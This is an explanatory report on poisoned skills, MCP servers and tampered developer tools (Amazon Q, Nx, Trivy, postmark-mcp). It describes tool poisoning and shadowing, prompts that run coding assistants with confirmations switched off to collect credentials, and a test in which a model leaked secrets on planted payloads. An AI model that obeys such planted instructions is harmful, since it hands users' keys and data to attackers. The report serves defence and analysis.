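# Poisoned Prompt and Tool Libraries for AI Agents: Cases and Defences

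## What agent components are and how they can be poisoned

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files, running commands or calling online services. Users extend their agents with components that strangers wrote. One kind of component is a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Suppose a developer installs a skill for checking a software project's configuration file and reporting missing entries. When the developer later asks the agent to check a project, the agent reads the configuration file. It also reads the files that hold the developer's Amazon cloud keys and GitHub login, encodes their contents and sends them to a web address. It does so because a paragraph in the skill describes the extra reading as necessary for "accurate environment detection" and adds that the user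 need not be told. The developer gets a correct report on the project and notices nothing.

The example comes from an August 2026 guide to plugin security by the software company Red Hat, which printed it beside a harmless version of the same skill that differs by a single paragraph. The attack works because the agent already has access to the files and the network and follows the skill's instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to find a bug or break a password. A component (anything from a third party that an agent loads) is poisoned when it hides instructions or code that serve an attacker.

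### The kinds of component

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, a skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description, and free-form instructions follow. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. A complete, harmless skill can be as short as this:

```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Summarises rough meeting notes. Use when the user shares notes from a meeting.
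---
Read the notes file that the user names.
List the decisions first, then the open tasks and who owns them.
If a task has no owner, ask the user. Do not change the original file.
```

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

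An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, as told in SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes local servers, which typically run on the user's own machine, from remote ones, which run on the infrastructure of whoever provides the service. Each tool on a server comes with a tool description, the text by which the model learns what the tool does. Here is one, adapted from an example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification:

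```
name: get_weather
description: Get the current weather for a place.
input: location (text)
```

Anthropic defines a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent, as a directory of skills, MCP servers, hooks and other components that the agent installs and loads as one unit. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts.

Some components are only text. An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, gives a coding agent standing instructions for a folder, and a developer who copies someone else's project gets its instruction files along with the code. A shared prompt is model input that one person publishes for others to reuse, sometimes with settings for the agent that will run it. Ordinary software packages are also components, since agents depend on them and often install them without being asked.

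Most agent components come from registries, which are public sites that people and agents install them from. npm (for JavaScript packages), PyPI (for Python) and Open VSX (for code-editor extensions) distribute general software, while ClawHub and skills.sh distribute skills.

### From publication to action

Skills are easy to publish. Writing one takes no programming, and Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces require no security review and that none ties a publisher's account to a verified identity. However, ClawHub added automated scanning after a wave of malicious uploads in February 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which lasted from 2023 to 2024, had stricter rules. Every plugin had to pass automated and human checks before listing, and its code ran on its provider's servers, not on the user's machine.

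When installing a skill, a user can read its description and, with more effort, its current text. But the user's approval covers every action the agent can take, in all later sessions, and is tied to the skill's identity rather than to the text the user saw. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. The gap is wider in a plugin, where a skill may invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, without the user approving each step.

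Next, the component's text enters the model's input. Skills load in stages to save space there. At start-up the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens further files only as the task requires. The model decides what matches based on the description, so a skill's author can word it to make the skill load more often. When the agent runs a script, the model receives the output but not the source code, so even a model that checks for hostile code may never see the code it has run.

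Text from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and instruction files reaches the model more directly. An agent asks a server for its tools and receives their names, descriptions and expected inputs. The protocol allows this list to change over time. Claude Code loads instruction files at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic warns that the model treats them as context rather than enforced rules.

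The agent then acts, normally with the user's permissions. Anthropic says of plugins that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". The risk depends on the program around the model. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs inside a sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach) on Anthropic's hosted service, but with full local privileges in Claude Code unless the user turns on its isolation modes. A skill's author may list the tools the skill needs in an optional field. Claude Code checks that field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

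A skill that can write files can also add lines to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and those lines will steer the agent in later sessions, even when nobody uses the skill.

### Why the model cannot tell good instructions from bad

Web programmers long ago faced a similar problem, when attackers typed fragments of database commands into forms and the site's database executed them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's values through separate channels, so that the database could never read a value as part of the command. Li and colleagues use the comparison to show that language models lack this separation. A model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and the contents of any files as text, and processes it all in the same way. Developers can train a model to give some passages more authority than others, but training produces only a tendency, which is far less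 reliable than separate channels. Separate channels would do little against a poisoned skill anyway, because a skill consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

The remaining check is to judge whether a skill's purpose justifies each step in its instructions. An instruction to read Amazon cloud keys belongs in a skill that deploys software to Amazon's cloud, but not in one that checks a configuration file. Red Hat lists warning signs, such as file paths outside the task, web addresses assembled from file contents, and requests to keep quiet about a step, but concedes that a legitimate skill may contain most of them. However, the same author writes both the stated purpose and the steps, so a competent attacker will make them match.

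Models refuse some hostile instructions, and they differ in how often. A test by researchers at Pluto Security, recounted by Red Hat, shows that an attacker may need little disguise. Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, passed the contents of rule files in the project folder to the model through a channel that the model trusts. The researchers wrote five hostile payloads in the style of ordinary project conventions. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked environment variables and local secrets in response to all five and flagged none of them. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, reasoning that a user who marks a folder as trusted has also trusted the instructions in it. Five handmade attempts on one model, which Anthropic has since superseded, are too few to establish a general rate, but they make it hard to rely on the model to detect hostile instructions as the only safeguard.

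### Code that runs and text that persuades

The payload of a poisoned component can be code, text or both. Code can run at installation, since many package installers execute scripts that come with the package. It can also run at start-up, when hooks fire and local MCP servers launch, or when the agent uses a tool or a bundled script. The model does not review any of this code, so the model's caution offers no protection against it.

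Malicious text instructions work only if the model follows them. But the attacker doesn't have to write a program, and tools that search code for dangerous operations miss the instructions because there is no code to search. Red Hat observes that three lines of theft instructions in a careful 200-line skill read like part of a good skill.

| Component | Text that reaches the model | Code that can run |
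| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Name and description at start-up, the rest on use | Bundled scripts |
| MCP server | Tool descriptions and the results of calls | The server program, locally or on its operator's machines |
| Plugin | The text of its skills and commands | Hooks, scripts and MCP servers |
| Instruction file | The whole file, at the start of a conversation | None of its own |
| Shared prompt | The whole prompt, on use | None of its own |
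| Software package | Little, unless the agent reads its documentation | Installation scripts and the package's functions |

Attackers often combine the two. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub skills whose text told the agent or user to complete a fake prerequisite before using the skill. The text only had to get a command run, which then fetched and ran an infostealer, a conventional type of malware that collects credentials and files from a machine and sends them to its operator.

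### Tool poisoning

When the hostile text sits in a tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning. The name and the first public demonstration come from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025. They built an MCP server with one tool, which added two numbers and took a third input called "sidenote". A passage in the tool's description, marked as important, told the model to read two files first and pass their contents along as the sidenote. The files were the settings file in which the coding agent Cursor lists its MCP servers and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines. The passage also told the model to talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

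Cursor followed the instructions in the description. It asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the dialog did not show the full inputs, so the key never appeared on screen. The attack worked because the model received the complete description while the user saw only a tool name and a summary. The protocol's rules for tools now recommend that an agent show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server. A complete display would have exposed the attack to anyone who read it, and blocking access to the SSH folder would have protected the key even if no one did.

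In a second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one with another tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent every message to that address, even when the user had specified another recipient. The malicious tool did not have to run, because its description was already in the model's input alongside the email tool's. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

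Shadowing also explains why an attacker would poison tool descriptions. A local MCP server is a program on the user's machine, and unless something confines it, its code can open the SSH key without the model's help. The operator of a remote server can get local files, or data that belongs to other servers, only by persuading the agent to hand them over. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution, and descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each user must still work out which servers deserve trust. Invariant Labs sold security software for agents and had a reason to sound alarmed, but anyone can repeat the experiments without special access.

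### Three ways in

An attacker can publish a new malicious component under a name similar to a popular skill's, so that people who mistype or hurry install it by mistake. Inflated download counts reassure those who check. The attacker can also word the description so that the agent's model picks this skill over others for valuable tasks. Because the component is malicious from the start, careful inspection before installation may catch it.

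Inspection does much less against a component that starts out clean and changes later. Its publisher can wait until it has users and then alter it, and the earlier approval still applies. Invariant Labs describes the MCP version of this attack, called a rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The operator of a remote server can do this without releasing a new version. A skill can also fetch instructions from a web address each time it runs, so its instructions can change even if its published files never do. Pinning a component to an exact version or content hash freezes what the user installed, but it doesn't control text that arrives from elsewhere at run time.

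In the remaining case, the publisher is honest but someone else tampers with a release. An attacker with a stolen password or access token can publish under a trusted name and reach everyone who already uses the component. Checking the publisher's reputation won't reveal the attack, because the publisher has earned that reputation. Red Hat points out that Claude Code plugins increase this risk because reinstalling one fetches whatever is currently on the project's main branch, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin after it.

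### What a thief finds on a developer's machine

Credentials are secrets that grant access, such as passwords, API keys, tokens and SSH keys. Developers keep many of them in ordinary files so that their tools can work without asking for a password each time. These files include the SSH folder, cloud providers' settings folders, the GitHub command-line login, and projects' .env files. Other credentials sit in environment variables, the shell's command history, or the operating system's keychain. Agents have added another place, the MCP settings file, which in Cursor typically holds the credentials for every other service the user has connected. An attacker may not need to steal credentials, since a malicious skill can act through sessions in which the agent is already logged in.

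Stolen keys keep working after the component is uninstalled, until their owner revokes them. A cloud key can give the thief access to a company's servers and data. A GitHub token can give access to its source code and to the automated workflows that build and release it, which often hold other secrets. The theft of a token that can publish to npm or PyPI is the most dangerous for everyone else, because the thief can use it to release a tampered version of a genuine package and expose the keys of every developer who installs it.

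## Prompts that command the developer's own assistant: Amazon Q, Nx and Trivy

Between July 2025 and February 2026, attackers tampered with releases of three genuine developer tools: Amazon's Q Developer extension, the build tool Nx, and an extension for the security scanner Trivy. The tampered releases contained a prompt in plain English and code meant to give it as a task to an AI coding assistant the developer had already installed. The code was written to start the assistant with its requests for confirmation switched off.

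This is possible because many coding assistants also run as command-line programs. A developer types the program's name and a task, and the assistant asks for confirmation before it changes files or runs commands. Vendors offer an option that turns these questions off for unattended jobs such as overnight tests. Any other program on the machine can start the assistant with the same option, under the developer's account and logins, even when the developer isn't using an assistant. The assistant can't distinguish a task supplied by a program from one typed by a person, so the hostile text reaches the model as the user's own request, which normally carries more authority than a tool description.

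### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. According to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025), the extension had nearly one million installs when a hacker added unapproved code to its public GitHub repository on 13 July 2025. Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained that code, on 17 July.

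The first public account was 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. It quotes the opening of the prompt, which told an agent with file tools and a command line to "clean a system to a near-factory state" by deleting files and cloud resources. SC Media reported that the agent was to delete the cloud resources with the command-line program of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A developer can usually rebuild a wiped laptop, but the AWS program can delete whatever the developer's cloud account has the right to delete, which may include a company's servers and stored data.

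AWS and the attacker describe the break-in differently. The attacker told 404 Media that they had simply submitted a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can send to a public project. An opinion column, Advisory Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025), dates the request to late June and says Amazon approved it without spotting the malicious commands. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) instead blames a GitHub access token in the company's build configuration that had more rights than it needed, which the attacker used to commit code straight to the repository. The next release included that code automatically.

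In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explained how an outsider could get the token. CodeBuild, an AWS service that compiles and tests software, can be set to build every incoming pull request. A build runs the contributor's code in an environment that also holds the token CodeBuild uses to access the repository. The attacker's code copied the build environment's memory and extracted the token from it. AWS found that the attacker had taken the token for two of its repositories this way, one for its VS Code tools and one for a programming library.

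Both accounts can be true if the attacker opened a pull request and that alone triggered the build, without anyone at Amazon approving it. AWS's account deserves more weight than the column's because it is specific and admits a weakness in a service that AWS sells. If AWS is right, ordinary pull request review could not have caught the prompt, because the malicious commit never went through review. A read-only token would have stopped the attacker. Someone reading the changes before release could also have caught the prompt, which sat in plain English in a public repository for four days.

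AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 and asked users to delete existing copies. On 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a code modification and that the issue had not affected end-users, but by 25 July it acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, noted that the attacker had reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and concluded that if so, AWS had failed the test.

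There are no known cases of deletion, and AWS says that no customer lost data. The public vulnerability record, Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), attributes this to a syntax error. The injected code ran whenever the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling Q's separate command-line program, which was supposed to carry out the prompt. The attacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective as a warning". Both sides agree that the code didn't work but disagree about whether the attacker intended that. The error doesn't show whether it was deliberate, and the attacker, having admitted planting destructive instructions, had an obvious reason to call them harmless.

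The attacker's access matters more than their intention. Someone who could get a prompt into an official release could also have added ordinary malware, so the claim that they could have done much more damage is plausible. The incident doesn't show whether Q would have obeyed the prompt, because the code failed before the model received it.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. The attack on it began with a workflow, a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. The maintainers added this workflow on 21 August 2025 to check pull request titles and print each new one to a log. The workflow inserted the title directly into a shell command, so anyone could run commands on the project's build machine by writing them into a title. It also used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target, which gave it the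 project's own permissions even when the pull request came from a stranger.

OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, reproduces the Nx team's security advisory with a timeline. Someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after the maintainers added the workflow, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon. But older branches still contained it, and the trigger uses the copy on the branch a pull request targets. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request, which the team believes targeted one of those older branches. Commands in the pull request's title started the project's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent the attacker the npm publishing token.

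Two days later, the attacker used the token to release eight malicious versions of the main package in about two hours, along with tampered versions of seven companion packages. When installed, each ran a script that searched the machine for text files and credentials, then uploaded the results in encoded form to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Anyone who found the repository could try to decode them. The script also edited the files that a terminal reads when it opens, so that the next new terminal would ask for the user's password and then shut the computer down.

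According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's postmortem, one part of the script tried to use assistants such as Claude and Gemini. The prompt described the assistant as a file-search agent. It instructed the assistant to list the full paths of text, log, configuration and environment files and save the list in a temporary folder, without changing any files or including their contents.

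This request is far milder than the one in Amazon Q. A developer might want such a list, so even a model that would refuse to send SSH keys to a stranger has little reason to refuse it. The prompt excluded file contents, so ordinary code must have collected and uploaded the secrets. StepSecurity, a company that analysed the malware, described the assistants as tools for both reconnaissance and exfiltration, but the prompt in the advisory shows only reconnaissance. StepSecurity also called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools. The attacker behind the Amazon Q release had tried the same thing a month earlier, but that code never reached the assistant.

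Neither the advisory nor the postmortem reports how often the assistants complied or refused. An assistant that complied would have left its list in the temporary folder, and the team told users to look for that file. A machine without the file may still have had credentials stolen, because the script also had its own code for collecting them. So the AI step probably added little to the theft, especially since a conventional script can also search a disk by file name.

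npm removed the malicious versions of the main package just over four hours after the first one appeared. At an even rate, four hours would account for roughly 140,000 of Nx's weekly installs, although many of those would have been of older, clean versions. Some victims had no project that used Nx. The team's own VS Code extension, Nx Console, installed the latest version of the package simply to check its version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malicious script.

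Two of the team's protections failed to stop the attack. Maintainers needed a second factor to log in to their npm accounts, but not to publish with a token. Recent genuine releases carried provenance, a signed record of the build that produced them. The malicious releases lacked it, but npm installed them anyway because provenance lets users check a package and does not block packages without it. Strumpflohner writes that the missing provenance revealed the attack. According to the advisory's timeline, however, a user raised the alarm by opening a GitHub issue at 8:30 p.m., and almost ninety minutes passed before a team member noticed it.

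Nx no longer publishes with npm tokens, so an attacker cannot steal one to publish a malicious release, as happened here. It now uses npm's Trusted Publisher system, which accepts releases only from the project's own build pipeline, and a person must approve each one. Users can also set npm to skip installation scripts, which would have blocked this payload but breaks some packages that need those scripts.

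### The Trivy extension, February 2026

Trivy, from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, searched public projects for build flaws like the one in Nx. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for the security company Pillar Security, concludes that a person chose the targets and made the main decisions while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. The evidence for the model is the account's speed, such as the eleven seconds between copying a project and uploading the first change. The evidence for a person includes ten manually started runs of the account's own automation, clustered in two periods of the day.

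Trivy's repository had a workflow that used the same trigger as Nx's and downloaded the code from each pull request. According to a comment in the workflow, this code never executed, but a later step loaded a helper script from the downloaded folder, so the attacker's altered copy of the helper ran with the project's permissions. The workflow also had access to a token that covered Aqua's whole GitHub organisation, which the attacker used to obtain the tokens for publishing extensions on Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace.

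According to Cohen, the takeover lasted less than 45 minutes on 28 February. The attacker made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension on Open VSX under Aqua's name. Robert, drawing on the maintainers' audit logs, dates the start a day earlier.

*Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* (van der Zee and Burckhardt) describes two malicious versions of the Trivy extension, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, which the security company Socket identified. Both contained code that did not appear in the extension's public repository, so a careful user who read the source on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. HEAL Security, retelling Socket's findings, concludes that standard review could hardly have detected the tampering, but Socket noticed it soon after publication by examining the extension itself. The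 official vulnerability entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), lists only 1.8.12, while OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) covers both, so a company that relied on the official entry alone could have overlooked a machine running 1.8.13.

Whenever a developer opened a project, the malicious code ran before the extension's normal start-up. It tried to launch Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro in turn, skipping any that were missing. For each it used the option that suppresses confirmation, whose name contains "dangerously" in Claude Code and "yolo" in Gemini and Copilot. The code also gave Claude Code access to the whole disk and turned off Codex's sandbox. The assistants ran in the background with their output discarded, so the developer saw nothing.

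The prompt in version 1.8.12 ran to about 2,000 words. It presented the assistant as a forensic investigator looking for evidence of misconduct on the machine. It instructed the assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud settings, API tokens and financial data, then find every way of sending information out, including email, Slack, ticketing systems and whistleblower hotlines, and report through all of them. The attacker cited American financial law and European data-protection law to present reporting as a legal duty and refusal as obstruction. Messages sent through a victim's own Slack or ticketing system would expose the secrets to the victim's colleagues, but it is hard to see how the secrets would reach the attacker.

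Version 1.8.13 had a shorter and more practical prompt. It instructed the assistant to write a report of installed tools, MCP servers, login sessions and tokens. If the developer was logged in to GitHub's command-line program, the assistant was also to create a repository under the developer's account and upload the report there. The attacker needed no server of their own, and the traffic would have looked like a developer using GitHub.

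Cohen found no public repositories with the name that the prompt specified. He suggests that nobody installed 1.8.13 while it was available, or that any stolen data left through the channels in the earlier prompt. The assistants may also have refused the task, failed to finish it, or made the repository private, which would hide it from a search. grith, which develops security software for AI agents, reports no evidence that either version sent data out. Open VSX removed both versions on 28 February, according to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, so a developer who waited a few days before updating would have avoided them.

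Aqua revoked the token that the attacker had used to publish the extension, according to Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack*, and began replacing its other credentials on 1 March. It later found that it had missed some, and that these gave attackers a way back in. On 19 March they redirected almost all the version labels of Trivy's GitHub build component to malicious code. This time they used conventional malware, which searched build machines for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets (The Hacker News, 2026).

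### What an attacker gains and loses by writing a prompt

Code scanners can detect little in a prompt, just as they can in the text of a poisoned skill. But the Trivy attacker still needed code to start the assistant. Cohen's warning signs to monitor include an editor extension that launches AI assistants when a project opens, and few legitimate extensions would also switch off the confirmations. Now that defenders know this pattern, attackers should find it harder to avoid detection this way.

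A prompt also spares the attacker from deciding in advance which folders and programs to search, as someone writing an ordinary infostealer must. The Trivy attacker could ask for whatever tools and login sessions the developer had and leave the assistant to work out how to find them on that computer. This matters most for newer targets such as MCP servers, whose settings vary from one agent to another.

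Using the developer's own GitHub login also helps disguise the upload, because a firewall that blocks unfamiliar addresses would let it through. However, the Nx attacker got the same benefit with ordinary code.

On an ordinary developer's machine, a prompt gives the attacker no extra rights, since the malicious extension or package can already read the same files as the assistant. grith stresses that the tools themselves included the switches that turned off their safeguards. Without those switches, the assistants in the Trivy attack would probably have stalled in the background, waiting for an answer nobody could give. But an attacker who controls the extension can write a conventional infostealer instead, so removing the switches would block only this version of the attack.

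This method has considerable drawbacks for the attacker. The assistant has to be installed and logged in, which is presumably why the Trivy extension tried five assistants. The model may also refuse. Permissive modes stop the assistant from asking the user for permission, but they leave the model's own judgement in place. Cohen therefore goes too far in writing that assistants in these modes simply execute the task without evaluating whether a claim of authority is legitimate. In the same campaign, Claude Code refused instructions that the attacker had planted in another project's CLAUDE.md file.

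Even a model that does not refuse may misinterpret the task, stop halfway or act differently on each machine. The Trivy code discarded the assistants' output, so the attacker would not have learned why an attempt failed. The attacker replaced the sprawling investigation in 1.8.12 with a few concrete steps in 1.8.13, which suggests that they saw reliability as a problem. Anyone who opens the file can also see a prompt's purpose, whereas investigators may need days to understand well-disguised code.

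Of the three attacks, only the one on Nx has confirmed victims. The attacker asked the assistant to run a small, harmless-looking search and used ordinary code to steal and upload the data, so the attack could succeed even on machines where the assistant refused or was not installed.

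## An email tool that copied every message: postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the publisher of an npm package called postmark-mcp added a line of code that copied the publisher on emails sent by other people's agents. The package was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that companies use for password resets, receipts and newsletters. The server already handled the messages, so the publisher only had to add a recipient. The publisher didn't write a prompt or search disks, unlike the attackers behind the Amazon Q, Nx and Trivy releases. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called it the first sighting of a malicious MCP server in real use.

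### A copy under a free name

Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, created the genuine server's GitHub project in June 2025. ActiveCampaign's *Postmark MCP Server* (2025) documents four tools, which send an ordinary email, send an email from a stored template, list the templates, and report delivery statistics. For example, a user can ask an agent to email the team about tomorrow's deployment, and the agent sends the message itself. The server runs on the user's machine and uses the customer's Postmark token, a key that lets it send email from that customer's account.

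Postmark's announcement, *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server*, told users to download the server from GitHub. Postmark had not published it on npm, where many JavaScript developers look first, so the name postmark-mcp was available there. Publishing on npm takes only an account and one command, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). The npm publisher copied ActiveCampaign's code and uploaded it under the project's own name, so users who knew the GitHub project and typed its name correctly into npm got the copy.

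Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the copied package's files, which name Jabal Torres, a Postmark employee, as the author. Torres works on the genuine server and signed Postmark's 2026 account of its development, so the credit does not identify who published the copy. The npm account that published the copy owned 31 other packages. Koi linked the account to a software engineer in Paris with a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects, and Semgrep also thought the profile looked genuine.

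### Clean for two days

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 only sent email. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives the same day for the upload. A 29 September copy of the security company ReversingLabs' record, *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, lists that version as 14 days old, so the publisher had reached it on about the first day. These dates don't support Koi's account of postmark-mcp, which said that developers had come to rely on the package over those versions and warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious.

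Version 1.0.16, with the added line, followed on 17 September, and the last version, 1.0.18, came out the same day. The package had been clean for about two days, too short a time for anyone to build much trust in it. But someone who didn't check the dates might assume from a version number like 1.0.16 that the package had a longer history. The GitHub project was already three months old, which may also have confused people about the age of the copy.

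Koi published its findings on 25 September. It had asked the publisher for an explanation, but the publisher gave none and then deleted the package from npm. The malicious versions had been available for about eight days. On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) listed every version from 1.0.16 onwards as malicious. An installation pinned to 1.0.15 would never have received the malicious line, but one pinned to a later version would have kept it.

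The tool sent other people's private messages to the publisher's mailbox, and the publisher's motive is unknown. They may have copied themselves on messages while testing the tool and forgotten to remove the line, which would fit the rush of releases. But someone who had made that mistake would have had good reason to warn users, and the publisher deleted the package without saying anything.

### Why the extra recipient was hard to see

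Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The agent calls the server's sendEmail tool with the customer's address, a subject, the text and any attachments. The tool has no input for a blind copy, but as the server builds the message, the added line puts the publisher's address in the blind-copy field. The server then passes the message to Postmark with the sender's own token, and Postmark delivers it to both addresses.

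| | What the agent supplied | What the server sent to Postmark | What the agent got back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Subject | Invoice | Invoice | Invoice |
| Text and attachments | Included | Included | Not repeated |
| Blind copy | None | The publisher's address | Not mentioned |

The model received a confirmation with a message number, the recipient and the subject, the same items that the genuine server returns. In the code that Snyk printed, the server added the extra recipient after the model had finished its part, so even a model that refuses every suspicious instruction would have sent the email. The tool never asked the model to add the copy, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the new line as telling agents to do so, and Koi similarly writes that an agent would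 obey if the tool asked for one. Snyk recommended its own scanner for MCP servers, which looks for poisoned tool descriptions, but acknowledged that this attack used ordinary code and no prompt.

A confirmation dialog would not have helped the user either. Showing every input would have exposed the theft in the Invariant Labs experiment, but here the inputs were exactly what the user wanted. The customer who received the invoice saw nothing odd, because email programs hide blind copies from other recipients.

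The copy also went out through Postmark, which the user's machine had to contact to send any email. The machine contacted nothing else, and Postmark's servers sent the copy on to the publisher. A sandbox that allowed the tool to reach only Postmark would therefore have let the copy through. Blocking the publisher's domain in outgoing traffic, as Snyk advised, would not have stopped the leak either, because the machine never contacted that domain.

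The extra recipient was visible in the code and in the customer's email log. The publisher had not disguised the line that added it. Semgrep notes that there was no obfuscation or conventional malware, and email programs normally set blind copies. But anyone who compared 1.0.16 with the previous version, or with the original on GitHub, would have found a fixed address at a domain unrelated to Postmark. Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to check their email logs because the recipient appeared there too, though few people would have had a reason to look while the tool was working.

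### What the copied emails could give away

An email can contain a credential that people don't think of as one, such as a password reset link. Whoever opens the link can usually choose a new password. Someone who gets a blind copy of the email receives the link at about the same time as the account's owner and can use it first. That person can also request a reset for someone else's account and wait for the copy. A second login factor may then be the account's only protection.

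Agents may also send credentials in plain text, for example when a user asks one to email an API key or temporary password to a new colleague. An invoice is less directly useful to an attacker, but it shows who pays whom, how much and under what reference number, which is enough to write a convincing fake message about changed bank details. If a company's support staff accept an invoice number as proof of identity, the invoice also works as a credential.

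In version 1.0.18, the line that adds the blind copy appears only in the sendEmail tool, not in the tool for stored templates, so reports that the package copied every email overstate the leak. The server also handled only messages that agents sent through it. A company whose website sent password resets directly through Postmark would not have leaked them. Since websites usually automate their resets, often with templates, the publisher probably received fewer reset links than the warnings suggest and more of the messages that people dictate to an agent.

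The code did not send the customer's Postmark token to the publisher, but Snyk advised users to replace it, along with any credentials that had appeared in emails. Replacing the token was a sensible precaution because the publisher's program had held it in memory while running.

### How many people were affected

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week for the package, and The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. These figures are consistent because the package existed for only about ten days, so the weekly figure covers nearly its whole life and is not a steady rate. Downloads are also not a count of users, because one company's build machines may reinstall a package many times, and automated services that mirror or scan npm fetch new versions too. As many as nineteen versions were released in three days, so automated downloads could account for a large share of the total. Some of the other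 downloads were of clean versions.

Koi estimated the damage from the weekly download figure. It guessed that 20% of the downloads were in active use and counted each of those as a separate organisation, which gave 300 organisations. It then guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi described this as guesswork, but the same article refers to "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails" as an established fact.

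Koi's range would put the total for the eight days before disclosure at between 24,000 and 120,000 emails. That total depends almost entirely on guesses about usage. If 5% of the downloads were in use and each user sent ten emails a day, the daily total would be 750. The estimate also assumes that every active user had version 1.0.16 or later and sent mail without templates. Koi sells a product that screens packages of this kind, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a large number, although it published its assumptions.

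Dave Ferguson of ReversingLabs doubted that the attack reached many people, noting that the genuine GitHub project had only two stars. He suggested that the attack may have been just a test. Stars are a weak measure of use, since people can install a package from npm without visiting GitHub, but the low count does suggest that few people were looking for a Postmark server at the time. Neither Koi nor Postmark identified a victim. Anyone who sent ordinary email through a malicious version leaked it, but the evidence doesn't show how many people did so.

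### What removal from npm left in place

Deleting the package prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept adding the publisher's address to each message until someone uninstalled them. Users also could not recall emails that had already reached the publisher's mailbox. A user who never read the security news had no reason to suspect a problem, because the tool still sent email as before.

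The entries in OSV's and Snyk's databases were more useful to existing users, since scanners that check such databases can find an installed copy of the package. Postmark was probably in the best position to find the victims, because all the copied emails passed through its service on their way to one address. In its public statement, Postmark asked customers to check their own logs and did not mention searching across accounts or blocking the address.

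ActiveCampaign now publishes the genuine server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp. Only people authorised by ActiveCampaign can publish under the @activecampaign prefix, so users can recognise the official package by its full name. According to Postmark's 2026 account, the server now identifies itself in each request so that the company can distinguish agents' traffic from other traffic in its logs. However, a copy of the new code would identify itself in the same way.

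## Shared prompts and instruction files: the LangChain prompt hub and a planted AGENTS.md

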